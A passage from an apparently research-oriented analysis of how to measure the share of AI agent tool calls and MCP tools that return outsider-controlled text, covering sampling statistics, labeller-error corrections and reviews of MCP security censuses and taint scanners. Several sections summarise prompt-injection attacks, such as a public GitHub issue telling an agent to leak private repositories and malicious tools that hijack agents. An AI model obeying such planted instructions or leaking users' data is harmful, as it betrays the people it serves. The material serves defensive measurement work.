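where B is the number of calls per session. With ρ = 0.3 and B = 5, the design effect is 2.2. Dividing 1,000 by 2.2 gives an effective sample size of about 455, which means the clustered sample is only as precise as 455 unrelated calls.

The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. According to *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, the 95% confidence interval for a rate p extends on each side by about

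1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × design effect ÷ n).

For a call rate of 60%, the interval is 55.5% to 64.5% with the clustering. It would be 57% to 63% if the 1,000 calls were unrelated. If every session contained only calls of one kind, ρ would be 1 and the sample would give only as much information as 200 unrelated calls, one for each session.

Sessions also vary in length, which shrinks the effective sample further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for an observational study of stroke patients, uses a version of the formula for groups of unequal size, 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1), where m is the average size and cv is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by m. If sessions still averaged 5 calls with a standard deviation of 5, the design effect would be 3.7 and the effective sample about 270.

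*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) computes the margin directly from the data, without a separate estimate of ρ. For every ordered pair of distinct observations in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the overall average. It then sums the products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. On the distribution in the table above, this increases the squared standard error by the same factor of 2.2. The method assumes that the groups are unrelated, so if one large customer accounts for a quarter of the sessions, the operator should probably group the calls by customer instead.

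Dividing the calls into groups before drawing the sample can recover some precision. This is called stratified sampling, and the tool is an obvious basis for the groups. A random sample of 200 calls could easily miss a tool that the agent uses five times a month, whereas 20 calls from each of the 10 tools would cover them all (provided that each has at least 20). The operator then has to weight the results:

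estimated call rate = Σ W_h p_h,

where W_h is tool h's share of all calls and p_h is the influenceable share of the calls sampled from it. In the invented deployment, 60 of the 200 sampled calls would be influenceable. An operator that forgot the weights would report 30%, which is the tool rate. With the weights, the three influenceable tools count for 60% of the total and the estimate is 60%.

Checking the same number of calls for each tool is rarely the best use of a limited sample. If all calls to a tool have the same answer, a few checks are enough. The operator learns more from extra checks on tools that are called often and whose answer varies from call to call, such as a page fetcher.

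The same reasoning applies to public catalogues. In Stein's data, 13 servers account for 79.3% of all NPM downloads, so a researcher could classify those 13 carefully by hand and sample the rest. One wrong label among the 13 could distort the result, as Stein acknowledges.

### Correcting for wrong labels

So far the operator has known which values are influenceable. In practice a labeller, either a person or a language model, has to judge each one and will sometimes be wrong. The labeller's sensitivity is the share of truly influenceable values that it marks as influenceable, and its specificity is the share of all other values that it marks as safe. The observed rate mixes correct marks with false alarms:

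observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation and its limits.

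Suppose the 60% of calls and 12% of fields in the invented deployment were a labeller's reported rates, and that the labeller had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 for both units. The corrected call rate is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 58.8%, close to the reported rate. The corrected field rate is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 2.4%, a fifth of the reported rate. Most fields are safe, so even a 10% false-alarm rate produces more false marks than correct ones, and only about 19% of the marked fields would really be influenceable.

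The effect is even stronger at very low rates. *The First Positive* gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test has no false positives, everyone who tests positive has the disease. If it has 1 false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have the disease. Lowering the sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces that figure only to 4.5%.

Correcting a low rate therefore requires a precise estimate of the labeller's specificity. If the specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected field rate would be zero, and at 0.95 it would be 7.8%. Over the same range, the corrected call rate would rise only from 57.8% to 61.1%.

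The operator can estimate both error rates by having an expert check some of the labels, but the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the result. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which the validation study had measured in only 32 people without HIV.

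Their variance formula, applied without accounting for clustering, gives the corrected field rate of 2.4% a margin of error of about 4.8 points either way if an expert checks 200 influenceable fields and 200 safe ones. Nearly all of that margin comes from the 200 safe fields, so labelling more than the original 20,000 fields would barely help. Checking 5,000 safe fields would reduce the margin to about 1.1 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, proposes a way to allocate the expert's checks to narrow the margin.

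The formula can also produce a negative rate. With a specificity of 0.90, an observed rate of 8% gives an estimated true rate of −2.4%. Chance can cause this in a small sample. In a large one, the more likely explanation is that the labeller had a lower false-alarm rate on this data than in the expert's check.

#### Error rates from the right unit and the right data

A labeller's error rates for single calls don't apply to whole sessions. If a labeller has a specificity of 0.90 per call and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 41% (1 − 0.9^5) of sessions that consist of five safe calls. Its specificity for sessions is therefore 0.59, and in the invented deployment it would report about 91% of sessions as exposed when the true figure is 85%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that reviews conversations with production agents, acknowledges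 a similar mismatch. The study measured the reviewer's sensitivity, about 0.2, over whole patterns of problems, but correcting its rates required the sensitivity for individual turns. It therefore presents the corrected rates only as a rough illustration.

Error rates may not carry over to different data either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When one language model graded two others on biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting one model's grades with error rates measured on the other can reverse which model appears better. A labeller that does well on GitHub issues may also do badly on database columns, because the signs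 that an outsider wrote something are different. Edwards and colleagues show how to correct each group separately, using its own error rates, which suits a sample stratified by tool.

Fiedler found that an alternative called PPI++ coped better with poor labellers. It starts with the rate that experts found in a subset of the data and adjusts it:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (labeller's rate on all the data − labeller's rate on the subset).

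The analyst chooses λ, the weight on the labeller's correction, to keep the variance low. Suppose that experts find 3% of the fields in a random subset to be influenceable, while the labeller marks 13% of that subset and 12% of all fields. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3% + 1 × (12% − 13%) = 2%. If the labeller is nearly useless, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will rely almost entirely on the experts. Experts have to check a random subset of the data being measured, so an operator can't reuse last year's checks from another agent.

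The confidence interval also has to account for both clustering and labelling errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made similar points. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the analysis drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and kept all the pairs from each. It also drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity in line with their uncertainty, then applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. An operator could do the same by resampling sessions instead of papers.

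#### Agreement between labellers

Many studies report how often two labellers agree, but high agreement can be an accident when one answer dominates. If two labellers each marked a random 12% of fields as influenceable, they would agree on 79% of the fields by luck (0.12² + 0.88²). Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

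Cohen's kappa is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two labellers.

Stein had 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. Agreement on narrow versus unconstrained environments was 72%, with a kappa of only 0.3. Weighting had its largest effect on this last distinction, so the rise from 14% to 45% depends on the least reliable of these labels.

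A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two labellers who read only the description of a database tool might agree that it is safe and both be wrong, because a public form fills one of the database's columns.

Asking the same model repeatedly has a similar weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies Kish's formula to repeated answers from one model. If the correlation between answers were 0.5, ten of them would be worth fewer than two independent answers.

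A single accuracy figure can't replace the two error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula, because it doesn't separate missed outside values from false alarms. If 12% of fields are influenceable, a labeller that marks every field as safe is 88% accurate but misses every influenceable field. Fan and colleagues report that their automatic system identified where values came from with 77.4% accuracy on 20 real MCP tools, but the formula can't be applied with that figure alone.

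### When the sample contains none

Suppose an operator examines 300 unrelated calls and finds no influenceable value. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication estimate this upper limit as 3 ÷ n when the number of cases, n, is more than 30. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

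Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models and calculates that an upper limit of 1% requires 299 clean trials. The number needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Kaur also calculates that it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds between a rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5% by a factor of ten. So 300 clean trials can make rates well above 1% implausible, but they are much weaker evidence about which lower rate is correct.

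Clustering raises the limit. If the 300 calls came from 60 sessions of 5 calls each and ρ was 0.3, the effective sample would be 136 and the limit 2.2%. But ρ can't be estimated from the data when every observation is zero. A cautious operator could therefore count each session as a single observation, which gives a limit of 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

Missed values weaken the limit further. If the labeller raises no false alarms but has a sensitivity of only 0.2, the limit for 300 unrelated calls rises from 1% to 5%, because the rule of three applies to the values the labeller marks, and it marks only a fifth of the influenceable ones. The limit can't be calculated unless someone has measured the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* likewise concludes that, without independent human checks, the 0% rate its reviewer reported for one batch places no bound on the true rate.

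Using the upper limit as an estimate of the rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits adopted out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. Suppose an operator compares the upper limits of two tools, one with no influenceable values in 30 calls and the other with 15 in 300. The limits are about 10% and 8%, so the operator would prefer the second tool, even though the first has the higher limit only because the operator has checked so few of its calls.

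For some tools, the rule of three is the wrong method. If a database tool reads a table that only staff can write to, all 300 calls are safe for the same reason, so together they are little more than one observation of how the company set up the table. If the company connects a public form to the table the next day, the 1% limit no longer holds. The operator would learn more by checking which applications can write to the table than by labelling another 300 calls.

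## Classifying public tools by what they say they do

Researchers with no access to a company's logs can still study the tools that anyone may install. An MCP server sends every client that connects each tool's name, a short description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. To take a census of these tools, researchers crawl registries for servers, start each server and request its list of tools. A language model uses the descriptions to label each tool's capabilities, such as fetching web pages, and people check the labels. Some researchers also run the tools to see whether they work as described.

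A census of this kind can at best produce a tool rate, because it has no record of calls or sessions.

### From 12,230 tools to 487

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, came closest to counting the public tools that return outsiders' text. They were studying an attack in which an agent reads instructions that an attacker planted in an outside source, collects private data and sends it to the attacker. Their system, MCP-SEC, sorts tools by the part they could play:

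- **External ingestion tools** fetch text from outside sources that an attacker might control, such as web pages, search results or social media.
- **Privacy access tools** read sensitive data, such as local files, contacts or search history.
- **Network access tools** send arbitrary text to an outside destination, for example by email.

Zhao and colleagues took servers from two hosting platforms, Pulse MCP and MCP Market, and from a public list called Awesome MCP Servers. They kept only those that a user can start with npx or uvx, two commands that download a package and run it with everything it needs. This left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools.

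A language model received all of a server's tools at once and wrote a summary, its reasoning and a set of capabilities for each tool. Three reviewers then checked the labels and decided by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools (46%) as having at least one of the three capabilities.

The researchers then ran the flagged tools. For each suspected capability, they wrote a prompt that named the tool and entered it into Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, using a program that simulates a keyboard and mouse. Where possible they used canaries, which are unique, harmless markers. If a canary planted at one point arrives at another, there is a path between the two. For instance, a canary planted in an outside source should appear in the conversation if the tool ingests outside text. Some tools depended on services where the researchers couldn't plant a canary because they didn't control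 them, so they accepted other retrieved content as evidence. A model read the resulting chat logs, and three reviewers again checked its conclusions.

Only 1,062 tools passed this test:

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Share of 12,230 tools | Servers with at least one | Share of 1,360 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 | 4.0% | 128 | 9.4% |
| Privacy access | 406 | 3.3% | 155 | 11.4% |
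| Network access | 190 | 1.6% | 96 | 7.1% |
| Any of the three | 1,062 | 8.7% | 370 | 27.2% |

The paper's headline figures are 8.7% of tools and 27.2% of servers, but more than half of those tools only read private data or send data out. For text from outsiders, the relevant figures are 4.0% of tools and 9.4% of servers.

Zhao and colleagues also write that the three kinds of tool appear in 121, 149 and 89 servers. These counts add up to 359, but the sum should be at least 370 if 370 servers have at least one of the three capabilities. The counts make sense as numbers of servers with only one capability. Adding the nine servers that the paper lists with two or three capabilities gives 368, still two short. The same reconstruction gives 127 servers with ingestion tools, and the paper reports 128, so the discrepancy hardly affects the 9.4%.

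Four large servers (Bright Data, Gitee, Chinese Trends Hub and Discogs) contribute 68 of the 487 tools, or 14%. If the collection had missed those servers, the tool rate would have been about 3.5%.

The model's labels mostly matched the reviewers'. For ingestion tools, its precision (the share of its labels that the reviewers accepted) was 86.5% when it classified tools from descriptions and 95.1% when it used chat logs. Its recall (sensitivity, measured against the reviewers' labels) was 99.2% in both cases. Fleiss' kappa among the three reviewers was 0.72. These figures don't require a correction to the 4.0%, because the reviewers' majority decision had already replaced the model's label.

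But the reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning when they judged each description, whereas the people who checked Stein's labels did not see the model's answers. The reviewers also averaged only 21 seconds per tool. They may have missed the same tools as the model, so the 99.2% recall is weak evidence that the census found nearly all the relevant tools.

There is stronger evidence that confirmed tools deliver an attacker's text. Zhao and colleagues built ten attack chains, each with a different ingestion tool chosen partly for its popularity, and ran each chain ten times. The planted text reached the model in all 100 trials. Private data reached the attacker in 36, because the rest of the attack depended on whether the model followed the planted instructions.

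### What the 4.0% supports

The 4.0% is best read as a minimum for this collection, because most of the study's limitations lower the figure. At least 487 of the tools brought outside text into a conversation when asked to.

The largest effect probably comes from tools that didn't run. A tool that fails for lack of an account isn't counted in the 487 but is still included in the 12,230. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't easily obtain, for example because the service required a credit card or a company login. Others needed a Kubernetes system, a MySQL database or a desktop program, and several didn't run reliably even when set up correctly. An operator who installs such a server normally has the account or the database, so the tool works in production.

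Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,666 flagged tools were suspected ingestion tools. If the share was the same as among the confirmed tools (46%), there were about 2,600, or 21% of the whole collection. This rough guess may well be too high. A tool that fetches public web pages often needs no account, so ingestion tools were probably more likely than most to pass the test. Some flagged tools must also have failed because they lacked the capability.

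Some servers fail before they can list their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 packages at random from the npm-published servers in the official MCP registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 (48.8%) started, while 150 failed, 53 needed credentials and 2 were unavailable. Excluding servers that nobody can start does not bias an estimate of what agents use. But excluding those that need credentials probably makes attacker-influenced values look less common than they are, because a server for a mailbox or a ticket system would usually need credentials.

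The restriction to npx and uvx excludes remote servers, which run on a provider's machines and are reached over the internet. Afsar found that remote-only servers grew from 42.6% of the official registry in mid-July 2026 to 49.7% in late August, overtaking locally installed ones. Remote servers often connect to online services where customers or the public can post, while many local ones work on the user's own files. The restriction therefore probably lowers the figure too, but this is a guess until someone applies the same labels to remote servers.

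The definition of outside text further lowers the count of ingestion tools. Zhao and colleagues found ingestion tools on only 3 of the 54 servers in their communication and email category, even though anyone with the address can write to a mailbox. They found privacy access tools on 9. Missing accounts may explain part of this, but the labels probably do too. In the attack chains, a tool that reads a Slack channel's history and one that queries a database served as sources of private data, but both can also return text written by outsiders, such as a guest's message or a customer's complaint. Only 11 of the 1,062 confirmed tools have both the ingestion and privacy labels, which seems too few if reviewers considered who could write to each private source.

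The definition also covers only text, so it leaves out the ratings and counts that outsiders can change.

Some tools also appear to be mislabelled. Hacker News is a public forum, so a tool that reads it returns strangers' posts. The paper's table of the ten riskiest servers lists nine tools on a Hacker News server as network access and none as ingestion, but the text beside it describes that server as dense with ingestion tools. Moving all nine to ingestion would only raise the 4.0% to 4.1%, but the example weakens confidence in the finer distinctions.

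The 4.0% could instead be too high for a deployment that restricts web-fetching tools to the company's own sites, because a tool that can fetch any web page counts as an ingestion tool whatever its settings.

Weighting the tools by use could raise or lower the figure, as Stein's download data showed for other categories. The change could be large, since Zhao and colleagues list 23.4 million downloads for the official fetch server and 4,600 for HAL, which contributes six of the 487 ingestion tools.

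### Why broad categories leave wide bounds

A second census gives a much higher figure for web tools alone. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for MCP servers, ranked them by stars and selected 100 by hand, with 1,856 tools in total. GPT-4o inferred each tool's main function from its description, and the researchers reviewed and merged the categories. The right-hand column below lists what we would still need to find out about each category.

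| Main function | Share of tools | What decides whether an outsider can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operation | 44.4% | Whether the tool reads from the platform or only changes it, and who can post there |
| Content processing | 22.4% | Where the content comes from |
| Web access | 14.8% | Which sites the tool may open |
| Database access | 7.1% | Which applications fill the tables |
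| File access | 6.1% | Whether the folder contains downloads or outside contributions |
| Terminal execution | 5.0% | What the command reads |

If only the web tools can return outsiders' content, the tool rate is 14.8%. If all the platform, database and file tools can too, it is 72.4%. The true rate could fall outside this range because some web tools may fill in a form without returning any of the page, and a content tool may summarise a document that a stranger sent.

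Platform operation accounts for most of the gap. For every 10% of platform tools that return outsiders' content, the total rises by 4.4 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 for every 10% of file tools. The best first step toward tighter bounds is therefore to split the platform tools, for example by separating those that read a board's comments from those that create a new board.

Shi, Fu and colleagues chose popular servers and classified tools by description, so their count could include tools that didn't work. Their 14.8% therefore doesn't contradict the 4.0% from MCP-SEC, but it does make it harder to treat 4.0% as typical of popular tools.

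Better categories would help only where the descriptions are detailed enough to apply them. Of the 1,856 tools, 65% have a description that covers only the basic function, and these descriptions average about 15 words or word fragments.

Descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares tools' descriptions with their code and reports a mismatch for 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%), and at least one on 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). Many of these mismatches may have nothing to do with outside data, so the 9.9% isn't an error rate for exposure. The mismatches do show that reading descriptions more carefully can't remove every error, and that some cases require checking the code.

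A model can also judge from a description who could influence a tool's source. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) presents a system that does this, called MCPSEC, which is different from MCP-SEC. One of its labels, attacker controllability, captures outsider influence more directly than a category such as web access does. Human evaluators agreed with this label 86.7% of the time, but they saw only the same descriptions as the system, so they could have made the same mistakes.

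### Labels that developers supply

A server's developer knows more about a tool than a researcher who reads one line of description, and MCP lets developers record some of that knowledge. Since March 2025 the protocol has defined four optional true-or-false hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with an open world. The last hint, openWorldHint, is true for a tool, such as a web search, that interacts with an open-ended set of outside entities, and false for one with a closed domain, such as the agent's own memory. If the developer leaves it out, clients are supposed to assume it is true.

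Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted these hints in the official registry. In July 2026 they contacted all 9,234 servers that listed a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Two smaller studies counted annotations on other kinds of servers, and the results differ widely:

| Tools | Number | Share with at least one hint or annotation |
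|---|---|---|
| Remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Random npm servers that started (Afsar) | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Popular servers on GitHub (Shi, Fu and colleagues) | 1,856 | 17.5% |

A single publisher supplies 45% of the tools in the remote census and sets all four hints on every one. The 52.8% figure is therefore a better guide to what other developers do. In Afsar's sample, each server had annotations on either all of its tools or none. This suggests that developers often decide whether to annotate a whole server at once, so we may learn little about the individual tool from whether it is annotated.

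The remote census has no separate total for openWorldHint, but its other totals put limits on it. All four hints appear on 61.7% of tools and at least one on 74.0%, so the share that sets openWorldHint must lie between those figures. Without the largest publisher, the range is 30.3% to 52.8%. The share that sets it to true is less certain. The most common combination (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% without that publisher, so an exposure rate based on this hint would largely reflect one company's template.

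Nobody appears to have measured how accurate the hints are. Trofimov and Novikov listed tools without calling any, and they state that their census covers what servers declare, not how they behave. The protocol doesn't enforce the hints, so a false one has no automatic consequence.

Even if the hints were accurate, relying on them would often give the wrong exposure, because openWorldHint describes what a tool interacts with, while exposure depends on who can change what the tool returns. A developer could reasonably set the hint to false for a tool that queries one company's database, since its domain is closed, but the database may hold tickets that strangers wrote. A tool that sends email interacts with the open world but may return only a confirmation. A currency converter might call an external service whose rates no outsider can change.

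*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes a more detailed set of labels for a system called SAMOS. A gateway permits or blocks each of an agent's tool calls according to labels that the tool's developer or the administrator has written by hand. Two labels record the confidentiality, high or low, of the places a tool reads from and writes to. Five optional labels list the network addresses, folders, environment variables, programs and software libraries the tool may use.

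The thesis tests the design on an attack against GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository, and one issue contains instructions to collect information from the user's other repositories and publish it. After the agent reads the public issues, SAMOS marks the session as low in confidentiality. When the agent tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks it.

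Low confidentiality is a warning sign here because strangers can post issues in a public repository. Elsewhere it can mislead, since anyone can send mail to a highly confidential mailbox, but only staff can change a company's published price list. To measure exposure, SAMOS would also need a label for who can write to the source.

A single label is also too coarse for some tools. GitHub's file reader can open both public and private repositories, so neither value fits every call. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return a label with each result, or that developers could split it into separate tools for public and private files. Labeling each result would also suit a count of influenceable values, because the label would describe the data the agent actually received. SAMOS is still a proposal with one case study, and no one seems to have counted the servers that use its labels.

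### Headline figures about other risks

Several security studies report high rates of "vulnerable" tools or servers, which are easy to mistake for exposure rates. For example, Li, Cui and colleagues found in *Les Dissonances* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026) that 75% of 66 real tools were vulnerable.

The attacker in that study supplies a whole tool. Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and were able to set up 66 of them. For each of the 66, their system generated a malicious tool, described as preparing the real tool's input or processing its output, and added it to the agent's toolset. One was described as building the comma-separated list that a YouTube search tool takes as input. The real tool counted as vulnerable if the agent ran the malicious one just before or just after it in at least one of five tests. By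 this measure, 50 of the 66 tools were vulnerable.

The result is good evidence that agents are easily persuaded to use an unnecessary tool. But the attacker is a tool's supplier, not an outsider, and the study also counts tools whose values no outsider can change. For example, Li and colleagues hijacked a tool that returns the current date in 43.6% of tests with an improved version of the attack.

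The rates in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) concern data that goes into a tool. Li and Gao's scanner looks for code that passes an argument to a dangerous operation without any check. One server, for example, passes an argument straight to a function that runs text as program code. The scanner flagged 833 servers across four registries for such flaws. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found that 4 were false alarms.

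An outsider might exploit such a flaw by influencing the arguments the agent chooses, as in the Kubernetes log demonstration. But whether a tool has the flaw is a separate question from whether it returns outsiders' data. A well-written page fetcher doesn't have the flaw, yet it returns outsiders' text whenever an agent opens a page that an outsider wrote. A calculator that runs its argument as code has this dangerous flaw, even though outsiders can't change the sum of two numbers.

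Li and Gao report that 4.44% of servers on the registry mcp.so are vulnerable, and 1.2% on MCP Store. The 4.44% is 377 vulnerable servers divided by 8,484, which the paper gives as the number of tools extracted from the registry. If that description is right, 4.44% is neither a server rate nor a tool rate, and it can't be compared directly with the similar 4.0% from MCP-SEC.

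## Tracing return values through the source code of tools

A tool's source code contains the steps that produce its return value, though its description may omit where the data comes from. Researchers can use static taint tracking to follow those steps without running the tool. They list the places where outside data enters a program (sources) and the places where its arrival matters (sinks), and software checks whether data can get from a source to a sink. To measure exposure, the sources would be calls that read web responses, files, logs or the output of other commands, and the sink would be the value the tool returns to the agent.

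Most security scanners look for sinks other than return values, such as functions that run shell commands. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a system for MCP servers that traces both the agent's arguments into dangerous operations and outside data into return values.

### From a web page to a returned field

The paper's running example is fetch_html, a tool that downloads a web page and returns its HTML, the text from which a browser builds the page. Simplified to the return side, the code does this:

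```
response = fetch(url)
html = response.text()
html = applyLengthLimits(html)
return { type: "text", text: html }
```

MCP-BiFlow first has to find these lines. The server announces fetch_html in one function, receives calls to all its tools in another, and downloads the page in a separate file. MCP-BiFlow matches the announced name to the branch that handles calls to that name, then follows that branch to the function that downloads the page. Developers organise this code in many ways. Hou and colleagues inspected 200 projects by hand and found that 22% did not fit neatly into any of the three main patterns. Their system recognises 10 ways to announce a tool and 16 ways to route a call.

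On the return side, the trace then runs backwards:

1. It starts at the returned object and takes it apart. The "type" field always holds the same word, so it contains no outside data. The "text" field holds the variable html.
2. The variable html comes from applyLengthLimits, which cuts the page to a maximum length. What remains is still part of the page, so the trace continues to the function's input.
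3. That input comes from response.text(), which reads the body of the website's reply. A built-in rule classifies this call as an external source, so the "text" field depends on outside data.

Data stays marked when the code assigns it to a variable, stores it in a field, passes it to a function or receives it back as a result. An object with a marked part counts as marked too. If S_ext stands for the external sources and K_ret for the return values, the analysis computes everything that data from S_ext can reach (R_f) and everything that can contribute to K_ret (R_b), and keeps the overlap:

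I_ret = R_f(S_ext) ∩ R_b(K_ret).

If fetch_html downloaded the page but returned only the word "done", the overlap would contain no path.

The real function also refuses to open private network addresses. This check protects internal systems but doesn't change the text of the pages that the function opens. It makes outside influence on the result more likely, because it excludes internal pages that only staff could have written.

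MCP-BiFlow's built-in rules cover web responses, data parsed from remote replies, file contents, command output, documentation and several kinds of log. But a value's origin can be unclear, for example when a developer wraps a download in a function with an uninformative name or decodes only part of the reply. In unclear cases, MCP-BiFlow extracts the code that produced the value and uses a language model, GPT-5.3 Codex, to judge whether the value carries untrusted outside content. The model also helps to judge whether a safety check blocks a path, but the tracing mostly follows fixed rules.

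### What the evaluation tested

Hou and colleagues first ran MCP-BiFlow on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers. It found 30, while the best of four other scanners found 11. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis engine, found one.

The results on these 32 cases are good evidence that MCP-BiFlow finds dangerous uses of a tool's arguments, but weaker evidence that it finds dangerous return values. In all 32, an argument reaches a dangerous operation. Only eight, including the Kubernetes log case, also have a step on the return side, and none involves returned content alone. Because every case is vulnerable, the test measures sensitivity but not specificity, and the Rogan-Gladen correction needs both.

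According to the paper's text, one of the two misses was the flaw behind the fetch_html example, although the results table appears to count it as found. The stated cause is how the arguments enter the function, so the miss doesn't imply that tracing the return value fails.

The researchers then collected 75,380 repository links from three registries. After removing duplicates, clients, templates and archived projects, they kept the 15,452 repositories written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They merged near-duplicate results into 549 candidate clusters on 424 servers, then reviewed the highest-risk results by hand. The final review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths on 87 servers.

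The paper also measures the language model's contribution, using 859 reviewed instances (one server can supply several). When MCP-BiFlow identified sources with fixed rules alone, it produced only 621 of these instances, missing more than a quarter, and the number of confirmed instances fell from 424 to 324. The model judges unclear sources in both directions, and the paper doesn't report the directions separately, so the loss for return values alone could be larger or smaller.

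### Why 87 in 15,452 is not an exposure rate

Dividing 87 by 15,452 gives 0.56%, but this rate reflects only paths that end in a dangerous operation. Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 end in code execution, 5 in database queries and 2 in web requests that an attacker can redirect. Hou and colleagues give no count of tools that merely return outside content.

In one of the paper's cases, the server search-solodit-mcp retrieves public vulnerability reports from a website called Solodit and runs part of the website's reply as program code. If the developer replaced that step with a safe way of reading the data, the server would no longer be vulnerable in this way, but the agent would still receive the same reports.

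Reviewers also excluded candidates for reasons unrelated to exposure. They rejected 216 clusters in the first pass, 175 of them because user input didn't control where a request went or because the destination was fixed. But a tool that always queries the same public forum has a fixed destination and still returns strangers' posts.

The census by Zhao and colleagues found confirmed ingestion tools on 9.4% of its servers, about 17 times the 0.56%. The two collections differ, but we would expect such a gap if most tools that return outside text have no exploitable flaw. The denominator is also a poor stand-in for the tools that agents use. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a crawl of six marketplaces in which more than half of the listed MCP projects were invalid or of low value. Hou and colleagues' filters would have removed some of these, but valid public code may still be unused.

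*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger scan, covering 39,884 repositories. It found 106 previously unknown flaws, each confirmed by getting an agent to trigger it. It traces only from a tool's arguments (the sources) to functions that run shell commands, send web requests or access files (the sinks). In fetch_html, it would follow the address from the agent's call only as far as the download, while return-side tracing starts from the downloaded content.

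VIPER-MCP's accuracy figures don't carry over to return values either. It triggered flaws on 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 benign ones, but 67 of the vulnerable servers were ones it had found earlier. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that it doesn't look for, so all ten were presumably among the other 63 servers, where its success rate would be 84%. Servers counted as benign if two experts found no exploitable flaw of this kind, so a well-written page fetcher would count as benign even though it can return text written by an attacker.

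*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* reports that 92.3% of the tools it examined do not sanitise external data before returning it to the model. This figure does not measure how many tools receive external data. The paper recommends that a tool return only an identifier, a count or a status when the task needs no more. This would leave attackers no room for instructions, although an outsider might still be able to change the count.

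### Turning the scanner into a counter

Hou and colleagues have published MCP-BiFlow and its data, so someone could adapt the analysis to count the tools that return outside content. The reviewed findings wouldn't be enough for this count, because the researchers selected them for risk. A new study would have to run the return-side analysis on a random sample of servers and keep every path, including those that end only in a returned field. It would also have to switch off any rule that drops a path because the destination is fixed.

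The first stage of MCP-BiFlow lists each server's tools, which would give the denominator for the rate. Servers whose tools it can't find should go in a separate group, because treating them as safe would understate the rate.

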